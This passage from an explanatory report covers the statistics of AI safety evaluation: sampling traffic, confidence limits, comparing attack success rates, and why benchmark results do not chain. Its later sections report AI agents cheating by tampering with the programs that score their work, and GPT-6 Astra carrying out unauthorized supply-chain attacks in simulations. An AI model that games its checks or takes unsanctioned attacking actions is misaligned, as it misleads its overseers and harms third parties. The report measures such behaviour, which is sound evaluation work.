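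Stratified sampling can find some failures rarer than the limit of 1 in 200,000. Suppose a harm occurs once in a million messages, and a classifier flags 0.1% of traffic that contains 90% of the cases. The model then fails on about 1 in 1,100 flagged messages, so 10,000 replays would find about nine failures. The developer would have to sort 10 million messages to get that many flagged ones, but sorting a message takes much less compute than replaying it. The other 10% of cases occur in about 1 in 10 million unflagged messages, and no sample of practical size would find them. An estimate of the total therefore depends on an assumption about how many cases the classifier misses.

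### Whether a deployment distribution exists

The discussion so far has assumed that there is a deployment distribution to sample from. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, dispute this for open-ended conversation. They accept that anyone can assign a probability to every possible input, but say that doing so gives no reason to believe future inputs will follow those probabilities. What a user types next depends on the user's choices, the model's last answer, the interface and the task, and a record of past conversations does not identify how these combine. They argue that a benchmark average can't serve as a guarantee without a justified assumption that connects test data to future use.

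Mukundan and colleagues make an exception for bounded workflows. For example, a model that only sorts insurance claims might receive inputs stable enough to describe with a distribution. For other uses, they recommend testing particular scenarios and explicitly limiting conclusions to specific tasks, languages, tools and model versions.

Part of the objection applies only to future messages. The messages ChatGPT users sent last month had definite frequencies, and a random sample can estimate them without any theory of why people wrote them. Williams and colleagues have some evidence on whether next month's messages will be similar. In their two replays of GPT-5.4, the change in conversations since GPT-5.2, including any change caused by the new model's answers, accounted for at most a factor of about 2.5 in any category. That is small compared with the differences in failure rates between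 categories, which exceed a factor of 100.

The success of the previous rates as a forecast supports the same conclusion. That success is disappointing for replay, but rates would be unlikely to persist from one model to the next if the inputs were changing unpredictably. However, the evidence is thin, covering three releases by one company within about seven months, on filtered chat traffic. Rates also changed noticeably even during a single model's deployment.

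For ordinary chat with successive similar models, the forecast record is a reasonable answer to the objection, but not for new kinds of agents or for attackers, where the inputs depend most on what the model does. Even for chat, the record supports a forecast, not a guarantee. Williams and colleagues say their estimates are conditional on the traffic they sampled, so a developer who publishes such a rate should state which product, users and dates the sample came from.

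## Which safety claims hold without overlap

Outside evaluators rarely have traffic to sample, and developers still publish results from tests made of hard prompts. Those results alone can't give a deployment rate, but they support narrower claims, some of which need no overlap. The table lists five kinds of claim, from the least demanding to the most. The examples use the four-kind test. Model A is the model from that test, and model B is a second invented model that fails more often on disguised requests.

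| Claim | What it needs | Correct wording | Common overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model can fail | A recorded input and a repeatable result | "The model gave harmful instructions when the request was hidden in a story, in 4 of 10 repeats." | "The model gives users harmful instructions." |
| Test rate | A count and a fixed grading rule | "The model failed on 27 of 1,000 test prompts (2.7%, 95% interval 1.8% to 3.9%)." | "The model fails 2.7% of the time." |
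| Comparison of two models | The same prompts, settings, number of attempts and grading | "On the same 1,000 prompts, model A failed 27 times and model B 53 times." | "Model A is twice as safe as model B." |
| Rate for covered traffic | Weights, stable behavior and a stated share of traffic | "For the 10% of traffic that the test covers, the estimated rate is 5%, and it could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 23%." | "After reweighting, the failure rate is 5%." |
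| Deployment rate | Stable behavior, and either overlap or an explicit linking assumption | "If ordinary tasks fail no more often than the average test prompt, the deployment rate is at most about 2.9%, before sampling error." | "The deployment rate is 0.5%." |

### What one failure establishes

A failure that an evaluator can reproduce shows that the model can fail. The mix of traffic doesn't matter, because the claim is not about frequency. The evaluator must record the exact input and settings and rule out a grading mistake. Kaur puts the strength of such a finding at 1/ε, where ε is the chance that the procedure would report a failure the model can't produce. If ε is 5%, the finding multiplies the odds that the model is capable of the failure by 20. If the model passes every prompt, those odds barely change, because a model capable of a rare failure would usually pass too.

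Whether the failure matters in deployment is a separate question. Anthropic writes on its alignment blog that it depends on whether a similar setup could plausibly arise there and whether the model behaves the same way outside the audit.

What a safety result shows also depends on which safeguards were running. In *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models in a cybersecurity exercise simulated by a language model. GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. The testers had turned off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block such activity, so that they could measure what the model attempts without intervention. The result therefore describes the model without one of its safeguards, and the paper's title limits the claim to simulations.

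### The limit after zero failures

When a model passes every prompt, the evaluator can still calculate an upper limit on its test failure rate. If the model fails on a share r of prompts of this sort, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − r)<sup>n</sup>. The 95% upper limit is the value of r at which that chance drops to 5%:

$$r_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For the 520 prompts in AdvBench, the limit is 0.57%, or one in 174. For 2,100 prompts, the size of the largest of eight test suites Kaur reviewed, it is 0.14%, or one in 701.

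We can say with 95% confidence that the model fails on fewer than 0.57% of prompts produced the same way as AdvBench's. This limit does not apply to users' requests.

Even for the test distribution, the 0.57% limit may be too low. The formula treats the prompts as independent, but benchmark authors often write several versions of one prompt. If prompts come in families of m and results within a family have correlation ρ, the usual correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With families of 10 and a correlation of 0.1, AdvBench's 520 prompts count as about 274 independent prompts, and the limit rises to about 1.1%. Kaur calls this correction rough and recommends a statistical model that includes the correlation directly.

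### How many prompts each claim needs

Any number of passes gives an upper limit on the failure rate, though the limit may be loose. Kaur calculated how many passes some stronger claims require. Each column below is for a failure rate that the evaluator wants to rule out. The odds compare that rate with a rate half as high, because safety reports often claim an improvement of about 50%.

| Claim after zero failures | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
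|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 95% upper limit on the failure rate | any number | any number | any number | any number |
| The odds shift twofold toward the lower rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A model with the higher rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| The odds shift tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| The odds shift a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

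A suite of 2,100 prompts can support every claim in the first column, the top two in the second, and only an upper limit in the others. Kaur treats 100,000 prompts as the practical maximum, which is too few for a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 under even a twofold shift. Kaur argues that for harms that rare, developers should stop enlarging benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

The shift needed depends on how bad each kind of error would be. If a regulator considers the two rates equally likely before the test, and regards releasing an unsafe model as 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, the regulator needs a hundredfold shift. That takes 915 passes at a rate of 1 in 100 and 92,097 at a rate of 1 in 10,000.

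A single failure shows that a model can fail, but it doesn't establish how often. Suppose a test of 520 prompts is used to distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 100 from a rate half as high. Zero failures shift the odds toward the lower rate by a factor of about 14. One failure also shifts them toward the lower rate, by a factor of about 7, because a model with the higher rate would be expected to fail about five times. If the higher rate is instead 1 in 1,000, zero failures shift the odds toward the lower rate by a factor of only 1.3, and one failure shifts them toward the higher rate by a factor of 1.5.

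All these numbers hold only if the test inputs represent the inputs the claim is about. Kaur lists this as a separate condition and adds a third, that good behavior on the tested wordings carries over to new ones. Testing more prompts does not satisfy either condition. If the model in the four-kind example had passed all 1,000 prompts, the developer could make the strongest claim in the first column about prompts of those kinds, but the failure rate in deployment would still be 4.5% if the model failed on one ordinary task in 20.

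### Comparing attack success rates

Comparing two models' failure rates takes more prompts than putting an upper limit on one model's rate. If one model fails on 1% of prompts and another on 0.5%, Kaur estimates that an evaluator needs about 3,679 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With the 520 prompts in AdvBench, the chance is 22.6%. Giving both models the same prompts can reduce the number needed if they tend to fail on the same ones.

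Running more prompts can't make two rates comparable if they measure different things. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that this problem is common with attack success rates, the share of red-team attacks that succeed. In their medical example, 65% of patients survive for two years on a new treatment and 40% survive for three years on an old one. These figures don't show that the new treatment is better, because they cover different periods. They write that no sensible medical study would make this comparison, but that red-teaming studies often make similar ones.

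They set out two conditions that together make a comparison meaningful. The first, conceptual coherence, requires the underlying quantities to be comparable. Each quantity depends on what counts as a success, which harmful goals the attacks pursue, and what the attacker can do. The second, measurement validity, requires the reported rate to measure its quantity accurately. A grader that looks for set phrases may miss harmful answers that an expert would recognize, and may miss more of them for one model than for another.

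Two models that fail equally often on single attempts can fail at very different rates when an attacker tries repeatedly. Suppose two models each fail on 1% of single attempts. The first has a 1% chance of failing on every prompt, while the second always fails on one prompt in 100 and never on the rest. If the attacker gets 100 independent attempts per prompt and needs only one to succeed, the first model fails on 63% of prompts and the second still fails on 1%. Chouldechova and colleagues found a related pattern with 100 harmful prompts. As they increased the randomness of a model's word choices, the average success rate of single attempts stayed mostly flat except at the highest settings, but the success rates of individual prompts took on a much wider variety of values.

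A model's evaluation results also depend on the software around it. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) scored 180 transcripts from 0 to 2 on how well the answers helped users check them. Adding a prompt that asked for such help raised Claude Opus 4.7's average from 0.42 to 2.00, while GPT-4o averaged 0.33 with and without it. The prompt therefore widened the gap between the two models from 0.09 to 1.67.

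Kaur accepts the criticisms of red-teaming but rejects the conclusion that safety benchmarks are close to worthless. The two positions are mostly compatible. Kaur's sample sizes apply to one way of producing attacks and one grading rule, so they can't justify comparing rates from two companies' reports. The conditions set by Chouldechova and colleagues don't rule out comparing two models when one evaluator tests both with the same procedure.

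Kaur also agrees that an attack success rate is the wrong measure of a test's value as evidence. Suppose a red-team campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones. Withstanding five such campaigns shifts the odds that a model is acceptable by a factor of 7.6. If the campaign broke only 10% of acceptable models, withstanding it once would shift the odds by a factor of 9. To tell these cases apart, readers also need the success rate against acceptable models, which published results rarely include.

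A sound comparison on test prompts can still rank models wrongly for deployment. Suppose model A's measured failure rates are correct, and model B fails on 1% of plain harmful requests, 25% of disguised ones and 1% of borderline questions. Model B's test rate is 5.3%, twice model A's. But the three tested kinds contribute only 0.22 percentage points to model B's deployment rate, less than half of model A's 0.505, because borderline questions are much more common in traffic. Failures on ordinary tasks, which the test doesn't cover, could change the order again.

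### Why separate results do not form a chain

Developers often combine several results into one argument, but Reynolds (2026) argues in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that two well-supported results don't automatically support the conclusion drawn from joining them. For example, a red-team test might show that a model rarely produces harmful answers, and a separate study might show that a filter blocks most of the harmful answers it screens. By Reynolds's argument, these findings alone don't justify multiplying the two rates.

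Two results can be linked only if the end point of one matches the starting point of the other in five respects: the system evaluated, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. In a legal example from Reynolds, a model answers 90% of questions correctly when given the relevant texts, and lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in drafts from a research tool. Neither study measured how often the tool overlooks a controlling case, so both results can be true even if it does so on 20% of requests and a fifth of the finished memos are defective as a result.

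Companies have made this kind of mistake. Reynolds describes vendors who advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations because the tools searched trusted databases. In a 2025 study, Magesh and colleagues found that two leading tools each hallucinated on more than 17% of queries.

A chain can also fail when all five respects match. Let B be a model's test result, D the kind of answer it gives, and Z whether a harmful answer reaches the user. The combined prediction is

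$$P(Z\mid B)=\sum_{d} P(Z\mid D=d,\,B)\;P(D=d\mid B)$$

where the sum runs over the possible kinds of answer d. A filter study usually estimates how often harmful answers get through on average, whichever model wrote them. That average can replace the first factor only if the model's test result gives no further information about how well the filter works.

In the four-kind test, the model gave 26 harmful answers to plain and disguised requests, 8 to plain ones and 18 to disguised ones. If a filter blocks 90% of harmful answers on average across several models, one would expect 2.6 of the 26 to get through. But if it blocks 99% of harmful answers to plain requests and only 50% of those to disguised ones, about nine would get through. That is more than three times the prediction, even though the count of 26 and the 90% average are both correct.

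The remedy is to break the results down by kind of request, which requires no new test. Reynolds points out that an overall score can make such a repair impossible by hiding the differences that the next step needs, and the same is true of reweighting. Others can easily apply their own traffic shares if an evaluator publishes failures and prompt counts for each kind of request, but they cannot if the evaluator publishes only "27 failures in 1,000".

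Direct evidence from the place of use sometimes makes the chain of inference unnecessary. Reynolds imagines a law firm that checks 200 finished memos on one type of question and finds one defect, which puts the defect rate below 2.35% at 95% confidence. On a second type of question, the same tool and reviewers leave 18 defects in 200 memos. The firm can approve the first use without knowing the model's benchmark score, and its study does not validate that score. A sample of real traffic likewise replaces the inference from a red-team test, and an accurate replay forecast is not evidence that the red-team rate was accurate.

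### Gray Swan's cheating rates

On December 1, 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of its own safety tests. One test measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores their work. The tracker covers 20 models and defines the cheating rate as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives the highest rate as 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

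If the graders were right, the tracker shows that each model with a rate above zero can cheat in at least one of these scenarios. The models can also be compared with each other, because one evaluator tested them all on the same scenarios. The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be chance, but smaller gaps are less certain. Claude Opus 5.5 has a rate of 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gemini 4 Neon's rate of 8.0% is just above that range but has its own margin of error, so it is not certain which of the two cheats more in these scenarios.

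News reports have changed the meaning of some figures. Faisal writes that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of scenarios, which would be a fifth of one scenario. He also writes that attackers succeeded against one of Nvidia's models in 94.3% of 15 attempts. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, describes the same figure as the chance that at least one of 15 different attacks succeeds. If the attacks were independent and equally effective, a success rate of only about 17% for each would produce that figure.

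The tracker does not show how often any of these models cheats in use. Averaging over 25 scenarios gives each scenario a weight of 4%, and no company's work is divided that way. A model with a rate of 4.1% might cheat in 20.5% of runs in five scenarios and never in the other 20. A company that uses agents only for work like those five would see five times the published rate, and one whose work resembles the other 20 would see no cheating. Faisal reports that Gray Swan publishes separate data for each of its 11 environments, so a company could apply its own weights to the environments that resemble its work. It could not easily check how close the resemblance is, because Gray Swan keeps the test items private to stop developers from training on them.

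Twenty-five is also a small number of scenarios. According to Faisal, Gray Swan repeats each variant five times, which improves the estimate for that variant but adds no new kinds of work. If the scenarios were a random sample from a larger pool, a model that never cheated in them could still cheat in up to 11% of the pool.

Cheating rates depend heavily on instructions as well. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks under three prompts. The overall tendency to cheat fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under the strictest prompt, which listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant failure. Four models cheated more under that prompt. A company that gives its agents different instructions from Gray Swan's may therefore see different rates, and possibly a different ranking.

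Cheating rates from different evaluators are not interchangeable. In Kouremetis's study, 37.1% of successful runs involved cheating when models were given no instruction against it. The US standards agency NIST found cheating in 0.3% of its logs from Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. NIST's figure is a share of all logs, but the rate in Kouremetis's study is still about 15% when measured across all runs, some 50 times as high. The models and detection methods also differed. NIST says its figures show what its tool detected "rather than an absolute claim about the behavior of any model". AISI presents its cheating rates as lower limits because its automated monitor may miss some cases.

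The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes a much broader inference, that cheating on low-stakes tasks is a sign of worse problems where the stakes are higher. This assumes that whatever makes a model cheat in these scenarios also operates in more serious ones. Faisal cites some support for the assumption, research published by Anthropic in August in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. That is a reason to examine a model with a high cheating rate more closely, but it gives no way to convert 8.0% into a failure rate on high-stakes work.

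### What to report

Published results often omit the counts behind a harm rate. Kaur reviewed nine public documents on advanced models and found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both failures and trials. Kaur proposes a template with 22 entries for each category of harm, including those two counts, the unit of analysis, the upper confidence limit and the strongest claim the test supports. Vishwarupe and colleagues add a statement of which deployed configurations the evidence covers.

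These entries are enough for a test rate. Kaur's template also asks for the distance between the test and each part of deployment traffic, but an average distance doesn't say how much traffic the test covers. A developer who wants to report a deployment rate should add five items, filled in here for the four-kind example:

| Item | What to state | Four-kind example |
|---|---|---|
| Target population | Product, users, dates and safeguards | All messages to one chat product in a stated month, with its usual system prompt and filters |
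| Covered share | Share of traffic with counterparts in the test, the categories used, and what is missing | 10%, using four kinds of input; ordinary tasks are missing |
| Weight diagnostics | Average weight before any rescaling, largest weight, effective sample size | 0.1; 4.5; about 25 out of 1,000 |
| Bounds | Range with nothing assumed about uncovered traffic | 0.5% to 90.5%, or 0.07% to 92.3% allowing for sampling error on borderline questions |
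| Linking assumption | What connects tested to untested inputs, the evidence for it, and the resulting range | Ordinary tasks fail no more often than the average test prompt; no evidence yet; 0.5% to 2.9% before sampling error |

The developer should also state any reason to doubt stable behavior, such as a tool that was missing from the test or signs that the model recognized the test. An evaluator with no access to traffic can't fill in the covered share or the weights. They should enter "unknown" for both and report only failures, test rates and comparisons.
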